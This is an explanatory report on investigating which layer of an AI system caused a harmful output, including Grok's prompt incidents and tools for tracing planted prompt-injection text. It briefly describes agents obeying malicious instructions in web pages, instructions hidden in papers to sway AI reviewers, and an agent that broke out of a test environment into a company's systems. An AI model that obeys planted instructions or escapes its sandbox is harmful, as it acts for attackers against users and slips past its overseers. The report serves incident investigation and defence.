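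Suppose that 40 of 100 runs with both new versions are harmful, and that 4 would be harmful with the old prompt and the same random draws. Under monotonicity, the new prompt never prevents harm, so those 4 must be among the 40. The other 36 harmful replies then depended on the new prompt, so PN is 90%. But if the new prompt prevents some harms while causing others, some of the 4 could come from the 60 runs that were harmless with the new prompt. If all 4 did, every one of the 40 harmful replies depended on the new prompt, and PN is 100%. Without monotonicity, the excess fraction is therefore only a lower bound on PN, which lies between 90% and 100% for the prompt and between 87.5% and 100% for the fine-tune. A suspect that prevented as many harms as it caused would leave the harm rate unchanged, but could still be necessary for every harmful reply.

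Tian and Pearl illustrate the effect of confounding with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, an excess fraction of only 12.5%. Among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who declined it. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 deaths among those who declined it account for all of these. So none of those who took the drug would have died without it, and the probability of necessity (PN) for the two who did die is 100%.

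Resampling avoids confounding because the investigator chooses which version of each layer to run. A comparison of the clinic's live logs from before and after the change can still be confounded. For example, if the clinic gave the new prompt to its heart patients first, more of the conversations with that prompt would be about anticoagulants, and this could change the outputs even if the prompt had no effect. The lawsuit also illustrates why the investigator should resample this patient's conversation instead of relying on an average over all patients, since the suspected layer may affect their conversations quite differently.

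Sometimes the logs don't show whether the suspected cause was present. For such cases, *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) multiplies the probability of causation by the probability that the suspected cause was present, given the harm. Suppose the clinic had given the new prompt to a random half of its patients and kept no record of which half. Out of 100 such conversations, all with the new fine-tune, the 50 with the new prompt would produce 20 harmful replies and the other 50 would produce 2. The probability that this patient's chatbot had the new prompt is 20/22, or 91%, so the probability that the prompt was necessary for the harm falls from 90% to 82%.

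According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required that exposure more than double the risk. This corresponds to an excess fraction above 50%, which means the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the harm. Both suspected causes in the clinic's case easily meet this standard, since the prompt multiplies the harm rate by ten and the fine-tune multiplies it by eight.

### Why the percentages add up to more than 100%

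The excess fractions of 87.5% and 90% add up to 177.5%, which is more than 100% because most of the harmful replies needed both changes, and each of those replies counts in full toward both fractions.

From a baseline harm rate of 1%, the new fine-tune alone adds 3 points and the new prompt alone adds 4. If their effects added up, the two together would give 1 + 3 + 4 = 8%. The actual rate is 40%, so the interaction between them accounts for the other 32 points.

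People who have to divide costs or responsibility may still want shares that add up. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for this in the 1950s, originally for dividing the winnings of a group of players. It adds the players one at a time, records how much each one changes the total, and averages over every possible order. If the fine-tune comes first, it raises the harm rate from 1% to 4% (3 points), and the prompt then raises it to 40% (36 points). If the prompt comes first, it adds 4 points and the fine-tune then adds 35. The averages are

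$$\text{fine-tune: } \frac{3 + 35}{2} = 19 \qquad \text{prompt: } \frac{36 + 4}{2} = 20$$

which sum to the full rise of 39 points. With two suspects, the rule gives each one its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

| Measure | New fine-tune | New prompt | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | 3 points | 4 points | Rise in the harm rate when this is the only change |
| Excess fraction | 87.5% | 90% | Share of the 40% harm rate that would disappear if only this layer went back to its old version |
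| Shapley share | 19 points | 20 points | This layer's part in an even-handed division of the 39-point rise |

Shapley shares are a poor guide to repairs. Restoring the old prompt would lower the harm rate by 36 points, not 20. The rule also needs a harm rate for every combination of suspects. Two suspects have four combinations, but seven layers with two versions each have 128, which at 100 runs apiece would take 12,800 runs. (*TokenShapley* (2025) applies Shapley values at a much finer scale, to the individual tokens of a model's context.)

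The interaction can also be listed separately instead of being divided between the layers. Eytan Ellenberg does this for a drug case in *Reasoning About Individual Drug Causality in a Multifactorial World* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A patient with an untreated thyroid disorder develops muscle symptoms while taking a statin and another drug that interacts with it. Ellenberg assigns the largest part of the excess risk to the interaction between the drugs, then the statin, then the thyroid disorder, but gives no figures. For the clinic, the same approach gives 3 points for the fine-tune, 4 for the prompt and 32 for the combination. These figures are more informative than 19 and 20 because they show that most of the effect comes from the combination.

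The clinic's harmful reply would probably not have appeared if either the new prompt or the new fine-tune had been missing, so neither layer is "the" cause. Each party could have tested its own change and found little wrong. The developer would have measured 4% with the old prompt, and the clinic 5% with the old model.

### When either suspect would have been enough

The "but for" test fails in the opposite case, overdetermination, where either of two causes would have produced the harm without the other. Suppose a clinic's system prompt wrongly instructs the chatbot to tell patients to stop anticoagulants before dental work, and a leaflet in its document store gives the same advice. The harm rate is 1% with neither, 90% with either one alone and 92% with both. The excess fraction for each is (92 − 90) / 92, or about 2%, so an investigator who removes one at a time would conclude that neither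 caused the harm. Removing both together lowers the harm rate from 92% to 1%.

A part of a prompt can matter to the answer and still look unimportant when somebody removes it. An experiment in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) may contain a small example. It removes one part of a prompt at a time, samples five answers and counts how many differ from the model's usual answer. One prompt was a sum about how many hours two people need to finish a jigsaw puzzle. With the full prompt, the model answered "1" all five times. Without the size of the puzzle and the speed of the two people, it still answered "1" four times out of five. A person would need those figures to work out the answer, so the model probably reached the same number by guessing, though five samples can't establish much.

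Joseph Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of causation in 2005 that handles such cases. Roughly, a factor counts as a cause if the effect would depend on it under some suitable change to the other factors. The harmful advice would depend on the prompt if the leaflet were missing, and on the leaflet if the prompt were sound, so both are causes. An investigator should therefore test suspected causes in pairs as well as one at a time, at least where two of them make the same kind of output more likely.

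With agents, the order of events matters too. An agent may follow a malicious instruction on a web page and never open an email that contains the same instruction. Without the page, the agent would have followed the email, so the page was not necessary, but the log shows that the page is what misled the agent. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the probability of necessity (PN) is too crude for processes with several stages, where the definition has to include the path from cause to effect.

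### Compared with what?

An excess fraction depends on what replaces the suspected layer. So far, the investigator has compared the clinic's new prompt with the old one, which gave a harm rate of 4% and therefore an excess fraction of 90%. Suppose the investigator also tries the new model with no system prompt and finds a rate of 16%, because the old prompt had sent questions about medication to a nurse. The excess fraction is then (40 − 16) / 40, or 60%. If the investigator instead adds a rule to the new prompt against telling patients to stop a medicine, and the rate falls to 0.4%, the excess fraction is 99%.

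Each of the three figures is correct for a different question. The old prompt is the right baseline for judging whether the rewrite caused the harm, and the added rule is the right one for judging whether the clinic could have prevented it. The clinic would prefer 60% and the developer 99%, so an investigator should choose the baseline before measuring the rates and state it with the result.

A model without pretraining is a useless baseline for judging what pretraining caused. It produces gibberish, so the excess fraction of pretraining is close to 100% for any coherent output, harmful or not. A useful comparison would be with a model pretrained on different data, which is far more expensive to obtain than an old prompt.

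People rarely call pretraining the cause of a harmful reply, just as they rarely say that oxygen caused a house fire. Nor would they name the patient's question, although there would have been no reply without it. They treat whatever is always present as a condition and whatever is unusual as a cause. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock formalise this habit in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) by adding to the causal model a ranking of situations from more to less normal. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen. Causation then becomes a matter of degree, and an abnormal event ranks higher as a cause than a normal one. Two people can therefore agree on what would have happened in every alternative case and still name different causes. A clinic that gets a new fine-tune every month may see the model update as routine and blame its own rewritten prompt, while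 a developer whose customers change their prompts daily may see those changes as routine and blame its model update.

Looking at whatever changed is practical because, as Leveson (2026) observes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, accidents usually follow some change in a system or its surroundings. But doing so can hide an older weakness. If the model had always been liable to give dangerous advice when a prompt asked for direct answers, the new prompt would only have exposed the problem, and restoring the old one would leave it in place for the next clinic.

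### What would have happened to this one reply

Harm rates describe many runs, but the patient received one reply, which came from one series of random draws. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, developed a way to change the input and keep the draws the same. For every token $v$ that could come next, the software draws a random number $u_v$ from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability $p_v$ and picks the token with the highest total:

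$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v \,(\log p_v + u_v)$$

This procedure, known as the Gumbel-max method, selects each token with exactly its assigned probability. If the software saves the random numbers, an investigator can edit the prompt and generate the reply again with the same numbers.

Suppose the clinic's harmful reply depended on one token, and the new prompt gave "stop" a probability of 0.40 and "continue" 0.60. The random numbers were 1.2 for "stop" and 0.3 for "continue". Adding them to the log probabilities gives −0.92 + 1.2 = 0.28 for "stop" and −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 for "continue", so the model wrote "stop". With the old prompt, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.96, and the same random numbers give −3.22 + 1.2 = −2.02 for "stop" and −0.04 + 0.3 = 0.26 for "continue". The model would have written "continue", so the new prompt was necessary for the harm in this draw. "Stop" would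 have won under both prompts only if its random number had exceeded the other by about 3.2, which happens in one in ten of the draws that produce "stop" with the new prompt. The new prompt is therefore necessary in 90% of harmful draws, which equals the excess fraction.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step. This takes little memory, but the operator has to do it before anything goes wrong. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, instead start from a finished text and the model's probabilities, and draw random numbers that could have produced that text. Their method needs no saved state, but it requires access to the full probabilities and gives a range of possible answers rather than one.

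Ravfogel and colleagues also changed the model instead of the prompt, so their method is relevant to fine-tuning. They had the base version of Llama 3 continue the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, then used the same randomness to generate continuations from the version that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions. In one example, the base model described an Egyptian weightlifter, and the fine-tuned model described a squash player instead. The fine-tuning had nothing to do with sport, so a changed reply shows that fine-tuning affected the text, but not that it made the model more dangerous.

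The method relies on an assumption that can't be checked against any set of harm rates. Many sampling procedures produce the same probabilities but give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced the Gumbel-max method for such questions in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They demonstrate the problem with a sampler that lays four outcomes end to end on a line, each as long as its probability, and picks the one where a random number lands. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect how often each is picked, but it can affect which one a given random number picks. In their example, the sampler picked outcome 2. After a change in the probabilities, the same random number picks outcome 3 if the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, and outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3.

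The Gumbel-max method rules out some of the stranger answers because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means the replay keeps the original token unless the change made some other token relatively more likely. Oberst and Sontag prove that this property implies monotonicity when there are only two possible outcomes. But a whole reply involves hundreds of draws among thousands of tokens, and after the first difference, the saved random numbers apply to a different sentence. Monotonicity for the whole reply therefore doesn't follow. Chatzi and colleagues add that common decoding settings that exclude unlikely tokens can break counterfactual stability even for a single token.

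A wrong assumption can lead to large errors. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, tested several such assumptions on simulated systems whose true counterfactuals they knew. The wrong assumption raised the error three- to ninefold, even when it fitted the observed rates equally well, and more data did not help. Their systems were not language models, but the same problem applies to language models.

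Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the noise need not be fixed. Designers intend the sampling to be random, he says, so the original reply carries no information about what the model would have written under another prompt, and an investigator should just run that prompt. Since 4% of runs with the old prompt are harmful, the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the new prompt is 96%. The same reasoning gives 95% for the new fine-tune. Beckers also objects that the Gumbel-max method favours outputs close to the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) likewise points out that the method always makes the observed token more probable in the replay. When that token is harmful, the suspected layer looks less necessary to the harm than it does on a plain rerun.

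For the clinic, the choice is between 90% and 96%. Both are within Tian and Pearl's bounds, and choosing one over the other would not change the repair. Resampling also works on a model the investigator can only query from outside. Fixed noise may be more useful for reducing the work of comparing models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gave different models the same random draws and reached the same conclusions on benchmarks while using up to 75% fewer samples.

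### The objection to looking for a root cause

Many safety engineers think it is a mistake to look for a single cause of an accident. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists "root cause seduction" among the common traps for investigators. Finding a single root cause gives an illusion of control, and people who fix it without changing the process behind it have the same accident again. Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, add that choosing one event in a chain as the cause is arbitrary. A pilot or operator nearly always appears somewhere in the chain, so investigators can blame that person. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, hospitals' root cause analyses often stopped at human error and did not look for what caused it.

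Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that accidents increasingly come from parts that all work as designed. In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. A protection system had closed a line to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, but this trapped the gas that was building up pressure. The original tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with the reactor's heating liquid, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again. Leveson distinguishes three levels of causes: the events, the conditions that produced them, and the systemic reasons for those conditions. At the clinic, the harmful reply is on the first level and the two new versions are on the second. The third level includes whatever allowed a model update and a new prompt to go live in the same week without being tested together. *From Silos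 to Systems* (2024), which applies one of Leveson's methods to AI, gives examples such as developers who receive incomplete safety requirements or lack the time to meet them before a deadline.

The objection is right about naming a single cause, and the clinic's harm rates support it. The objection is much weaker against measuring the layers, because the investigator found the interaction by measuring all four combinations. Leveson describes the systems approach as extending older causal analysis rather than replacing it, and Ezell and colleagues combine the two for AI agents. They examine design and development choices, the conditions the agent worked in, and its reasoning errors as complementary views of one incident.

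The evidence about layers is also stronger than the evidence about organisations. An investigator can run the chatbot a thousand times with the old prompt, but cannot rerun the week with a later deadline or a more careful manager, so findings about organisations depend on interviews, documents and judgement. Leveson acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons between the newer hazard analysis and a leading older method, so the argument that systemic analysis prevents more accidents still rests largely on individual cases. The argument is persuasive here, though, because restoring the old prompt would cut the harm rate from 40% to 4% the same day but would not stop the clinic and the developer from releasing another pair of changes that nobody has tested together.

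## Testing the system prompt, the user's input and other context

The text given to a model is the easiest part of the system to test, because anyone who can run the model can change it. So far, the clinic's investigator has replaced the whole new system prompt with the old one. To fix the new prompt, the clinic needs to know which line caused the harmful output.

### Removing a line and putting it back

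The investigator measures the harm rate, deletes one piece of text and measures again (the dechallenge), then restores the text and measures a third time (the rechallenge). The model version, the decoding settings and the rest of the context stay fixed throughout. Suppose the clinic's new prompt has a line that tells the chatbot to answer directly and not refer patients elsewhere. The table gives invented results from 200 runs of the patient's conversation under each condition, all with the new fine-tune.

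| Condition | Harmful runs | Harm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, unchanged | 80 | 40% | 33–47% |
| Line deleted | 12 | 6% | 3–10% |
| Line replaced with neutral text of equal length | 16 | 8% | 5–13% |
| Line restored | 78 | 39% | 33–46% |

Deleting the line lowers the harm rate from 40% to 6%, an excess fraction of 85%. The rate under the old prompt was 4%, which is inside the interval for the edited prompt, so there is no sign that a second line also raised the rate.

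Restoring the deleted line helps rule out a change of model as the cause of the drop in the harm rate. The provider might replace the model halfway through the tests, which could make the deletion look effective, but the harm rate would then stay low after the investigator restored the line. Alternating between runs with and without the line protects against the same error. In medicine, restoring the original condition serves a different purpose because a patient may recover without treatment, whereas a model with fixed weights does not change by itself and each run starts afresh.

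Deleting a line also shortens the prompt, moves everything that follows, and may leave a later sentence referring to something that is no longer there. The neutral substitute in the third row controls for length and position because it has as many tokens as the original line but concerns something irrelevant, such as the clinic's parking. If the harm rate had fallen after the deletion but not after the substitution, the investigator would suspect the prompt's length or layout. Here it fell both times, so the wording of the line is the likely cause.

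*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists four ways to edit what an agent has read: using this kind of placebo, repairing an earlier error, inserting an error where there was none, and giving the same words to a different speaker.

A neutral substitute is hard to write. In an experiment by Jiayuan Liu and colleagues, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models played a game in which each player can gain by cheating but all do better if they cooperate. The researchers replaced all but two of 80 past rounds with invented records of cooperation, and one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The length of the history was evidently not what had kept cooperation low. But a long record of cooperation also gives the model an example to follow, so the experiment does not show how a neutral record would have affected cooperation.

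A model's response to a claim also depends on who appears to have made it. Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, unchanged, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims appeared as their own reasoning. An investigator who substitutes text should therefore keep the substitute under the same label as the original. Moving a sentence from the system prompt to the user's message to see whether it has the same effect also changes the apparent speaker.

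### What xAI found in Grok's instructions

xAI has twice traced public misbehaviour by its chatbot Grok to instructions placed in front of the model. Both times the outputs were replies on the social network X, where users can tag Grok in a conversation and it answers in public.

In the "white genocide" case of May 2025, xAI said that someone had modified the reply bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company's statement, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI reversed it and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the replies around the clock. It did not publish the modified text or name the person responsible. The explanation is still easy to believe, because few other causes would make a chatbot suddenly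 start raising one political subject in unrelated conversations, then stop once the prompt was repaired.

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI said on 12 July that an update to code upstream of the bot had added outdated instructions to what Grok read. The update had gone live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and the instructions stayed in force for 16 hours. To find the responsible wording, xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation is a test that removes one component), and it named three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread when it should have declined to answer.

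If that is right, the harm required a combination of the outdated instructions, a thread with something hateful in it, and a model that would follow both. xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. This is true in the sense that the weights had not changed overnight, but removing lines from a prompt cannot show that the model didn't matter, because the model stays the same throughout the test. To show that, xAI would have had to test other models with the same lines and threads and find similar harm rates.

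Outsiders could check little of this. xAI published the three lines but no harm rates, number of runs or explanation of how it decided which replies were harmful. Publishing the system prompts after the May incident did not help much either, and may have misled people. The public version contained a recently added line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July, and press reports treated it as the probable cause, but xAI later blamed lines from the instructions that the faulty code had added. Outsiders could still have tested those lines on a Grok model, but they lacked the full assembled context and did not know whether xAI gave developers the same version of the model that ran the bot on X.

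### Searching a long context

An investigator can delete the lines of a short prompt one by one. A chatbot that searches documents may read hundreds of passages before it answers, and deleting each in turn is slow. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that deletes many passages at once, at random, and works out afterwards which of them mattered:

1. Divide the context into $d$ pieces, usually sentences.
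2. Keep or delete each sentence at random with equal probability. Write $v_i = 1$ if sentence $i$ stays and $v_i = 0$ if it goes.
3. Give the model the remaining sentences and compute the probability $f(v)$ that it would assign to the original reply, or to one statement in it. The model does not have to write anything new.
4. Repeat with other random deletions. Often 32 are enough.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds of the reply from which sentences were present:

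$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

6. Rank the sentences by their weights $w_i$.

A weight of 3 means the sentence multiplies the odds of the reply by $e^3$, or about 20. If the reply has a probability of 50% with that sentence in the context, its probability is about 5% without it. Log odds are useful because they have no upper or lower limit, whereas a linear model fitted to probabilities could predict a probability of 120%.

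In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO regression, which sets most of the weights to zero by penalising their total size. This works if only a few sentences influenced the reply, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually true for news summaries and answers to questions.

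The scores measure what led the model to a statement, which may differ from what supports it. If a model misreads a sentence about dosage, that sentence should get a high score even though it contradicts the reply. But the scores concern the probability of one exact wording. If the model would give the same dangerous advice in different words after a deletion, $f(v)$ falls even though the patient is in as much danger as before. ContextCite is therefore best for shortlisting sentences. The investigator should then delete the top-ranked ones, resample, and count the harmful replies.

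Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether the method could find an instruction that an attacker had planted in an article. It ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. On Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones. In one handwritten attack, the planted text was not ranked first because it only got the model to mention the wrong variety of pool in an otherwise normal answer about a Japanese player, and most of that answer came from the rest of the article.

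In another case, ContextCite appeared to miss an attack but seems to have been right. The attacker's text was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about a town in New York State. The model did refuse, but ContextCite gave the highest score to an ordinary sentence about a protester who had burned himself to death. The model also refused without the planted text. An investigator who had found the attack by reading the article would probably have wrongly blamed the planted text.

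### Passages that hide one another

Deleting one passage at a time fails when several passages would each produce the same output, as when the clinic's prompt and leaflet both gave the wrong advice about dental work. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured how badly this approach fails. They planted a misleading instruction at five random places in documents averaging about 10,600 to 18,400 words, then used each method to pick the five passages that contributed most to the false answer. Precision is the share of the picked passages that contained planted text. The ranges cover three sets of documents, all tested with Llama 3.1 8B.

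| Method | How it scores a passage | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | Deletes only that passage | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 |
| Self-citation | Asks the model which passages it relied on | 0.21–0.25 | 2–3 |
| ContextCite, with 500 deletions | Fits a linear model to random deletions | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 |
| Single passage | Shows the model only that passage | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 |
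| TracLLM | Searches in groups and combines several scores | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 |

Each planted instruction here was enough to mislead the model on its own, so showing the model one passage at a time is as precise as TracLLM. It is also about a hundred times faster. But it works poorly when two passages mislead the model only together. In a test of that kind on GPT-4o-mini, it found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%. An investigator rarely knows in advance which situation applies, so it makes sense to run the faster test first and not to treat a negative result as final.

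TracLLM finds the passages that contribute most to an answer by elimination. To find five passages among 200, it forms ten groups of 20, estimates how much each group contributes, and discards the five groups that contribute least. It splits the remaining groups in half and repeats until each contains one passage. As in a Shapley calculation, it measures a group's contribution by how much the answer's probability rises when the group is added to various selections of the other text. It averages only the largest fifth of these rises, because a passage that depends on another for its effect has almost no effect when the other is missing.

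The method always returns as many passages as the user requests. When the document contained one planted instruction and the user requested five passages, precision fell to 0.24, though the method still found 93% of the passages with planted text. Most of the passages it returned contained no planted text, which is another reason to confirm a shortlist by deletion.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the repeated runs by reading the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Simple averages of these weights are noisy, so AttnTrace counts only the highest-scoring tokens in each passage. Passages with the same message also split the attention between them, so it repeats the measurement on random subsets of the context, which contain fewer such passages. On questions that require facts from more than one document, its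 precision and recall (the share of planted passages it found) were both 0.95, against 0.80 for TracLLM, and it took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100. It also located instructions hidden in a research paper to make AI reviewers praise the paper. The newspaper Nikkei had found such instructions in papers by researchers from 14 universities.

Reading attention weights requires access to the model's internals. For a closed model, AttnTrace runs an open one, such as Llama 3.1 8B, on the same context and output and uses its attention weights instead. The result then describes how a different model would have used the text. It may still point to the right passage, particularly if that passage is a blatant instruction, but only resampling the original model can confirm this.

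### What kind of input it was

A passage or message can raise the harm rate for different reasons, which call for different fixes. Four kinds of input are worth separating, and each can be tested by replacing it with a suitable alternative.

| Input | Example | Replacement | Meaning of a lower harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | A patient asks about a tooth extraction while on anticoagulants | The same question in other words | The model is sensitive to wording |
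| Ambiguous request | "Should I stop before Tuesday?" from a patient who takes three medicines | The same question with the medicine named | The missing detail contributed; the chatbot should have asked |
| Deliberate misuse | A user asks for help with fraudulent emails | A similar request with a legitimate purpose | The harm depends on what the user wanted |
| Planted third-party text | A web page hides an instruction for agents | The page without the instruction | The attack contributed |

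Deleting a message doesn't show which row it belongs in, because a worried patient and someone who means harm can write the same words. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the user's other conversations. Third-party text can also do harm without an attacker. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its context included a joke from Reddit. Deleting the joke would change the output in the same way as deleting an attack.

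Sometimes the cause is text missing from the context. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice when the lookup service refuses the request. Deleting text can't reveal such a cause, so an investigator has to add the missing record and see whether the harm rate falls.

Counting how successful attacks arrived also cannot replace testing each route, because the count depends on how often each route was used. In ActBench, a collection of safety tests for agents, responses from online services carried 84.9% of the attacks that led to unsafe actions. The benchmark's designers had put the attack in a service response in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify, so the high share is not good evidence that agents trust such responses too much. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the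 odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that attacks in service responses are more or less dangerous than others.

### Why a harmful prompt does not clear the model

The excess fraction for a request doesn't measure how easily the request elicits harmful replies from the model, because the model is the same with and without the request. Suppose that 30% of replies are harmful with the request and none are harmful without it. The excess fraction is 100%, but it would also be 100% for a model that gave a harmful reply to the request once in a thousand runs. This limits a developer's argument that the harm came from the prompt because it disappears when the prompt is removed.

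To learn about the model, the investigator has to keep the prompt and change the model. The prompt about a band that Goethals and colleagues tested produced 27 toxic outputs on Llama and 3 on OLMo, so the excess fraction for choosing Llama over OLMo is (27 − 3) / 27, or 89%. Removing the prompt might also have prevented nearly all of the toxic outputs. Both findings can be true at once, as with the clinic's two changes.

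The same holds for prompt injection, where a planted instruction works only if the model obeys it. Ezell and colleagues therefore list two factors when a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending out private data: the page and the system's failure to screen what it reads. The attacker deserves the blame, but the developer and the deployer are the ones who can fix the system.

### Finding the decisive step in an agent's record

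An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone notices harm, and its own earlier actions and their results become context for later ones. In 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee et al., 2026) reports that investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass found evidence they had missed before. Researchers are trying to automate this work by giving the record of a run to another model, called a judge, and asking it where the run went wrong.

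The 2025 benchmark Who&When, which helped establish the task, consists of failed runs by teams of agents. In each run, people marked the agent at fault and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the first judges found that step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. *AgenTracer* (2025) introduced a small model trained for the task, which outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

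The human labels are themselves opinions about what would have happened. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this weakness by creating the failures. Its researchers replayed the first part of a successful run exactly, inserted an error and let the agent continue, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known origin. The drawback is that an inserted error may look different from a natural one. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this on 311 of the runs, from an agent that plays text games:

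| Method | Correct step |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% |
| o3 | 56.3% |
| Word-counting classifier that reads each step separately | 100% |
| Rule that picks the last step with written reasoning | 99.7% |

Many of these errors can only be recognised by comparing steps. For example, an agent says it is ready to put away a book, but according to an earlier step it never found the book. The classifier couldn't compare steps and didn't need to, because the inserted steps used words such as "already" and "so" in a distinctive way. The rule worked because the agent stopped writing down its reasoning after the insertion. Xu and Gao then trained four judges on the benchmark's labels. All four scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. The untrained judges' scores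 fell by at most 9 points. A high score for a specially trained judge is therefore weak evidence that it can investigate a real incident.

Natural failures give a more useful comparison than inserted ones. In AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both, a word-counting classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Judges that read the whole record therefore seem to rely on more than word counts, but they still miss nearly half of the natural errors.

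Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that handle airline and retail customers, where success depends on the final state of a database. They replayed each failed run and looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one. In the rest, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable, and by convention that stopping point was labeled the decisive step. Always picking the last step, without reading the run, was therefore right in 67% to 96% of cases, depending on the data. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, this rule did little better than chance. Harmful outputs probably have a decisive step more often than failures in general do, because harm such as wiping a database comes from an action rather than from stopping early.

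Length is a further obstacle. The Who&When runs that Raj and colleagues used have a median length of 2,400 tokens. They also assembled 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens and had people label the kind of fault behind each. They then repeatedly told the judge model to challenge its verdict and look at evidence it had not yet read. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both wrongly identified causes and missed ones. These instructions raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 from 0.471 to 0.608, while merely asking it to reconsider raised it to 0.479. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either instruction, and 50 cases are too few to say much about the difference. On the shorter Who&When runs, the extra rounds lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437, apparently because there was nothing left to read and the repeated challenges only pushed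 it to abandon correct answers.

Judges do better on a coarser question. *Verifying the Verifiers* had judges decide whether a failure in a software task was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. Human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.929, far above the values for most drug assessments. The best automated judge, which could run the code itself, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to make up reasons to blame the task instead of the agent.

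### Replaying an agent from the suspected step

A judge's verdict is a hypothesis. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should call something in an agent's history the cause of a failure just from reading it, since a reader cannot distinguish a cause from something that tends to accompany failure. They want investigators to restore the agent's situation just before the suspected step, change only the suspect text, and let the agent continue. Anthropic used edited transcripts to investigate its own 2026 incidents. This test is reasonable for a serious incident, but it takes more work for an agent than for a chatbot, because the investigator has to restore files, databases and tools as well as text.

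The transcript also has to match the environment. If an agent deleted a database table and the investigator removes the deletion from the transcript without restoring the table, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the full effect of the error, the investigator has to restore the table too. The state of the environment can greatly affect an agent's performance. In ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same program, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they received a correct copy of the program before each one and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

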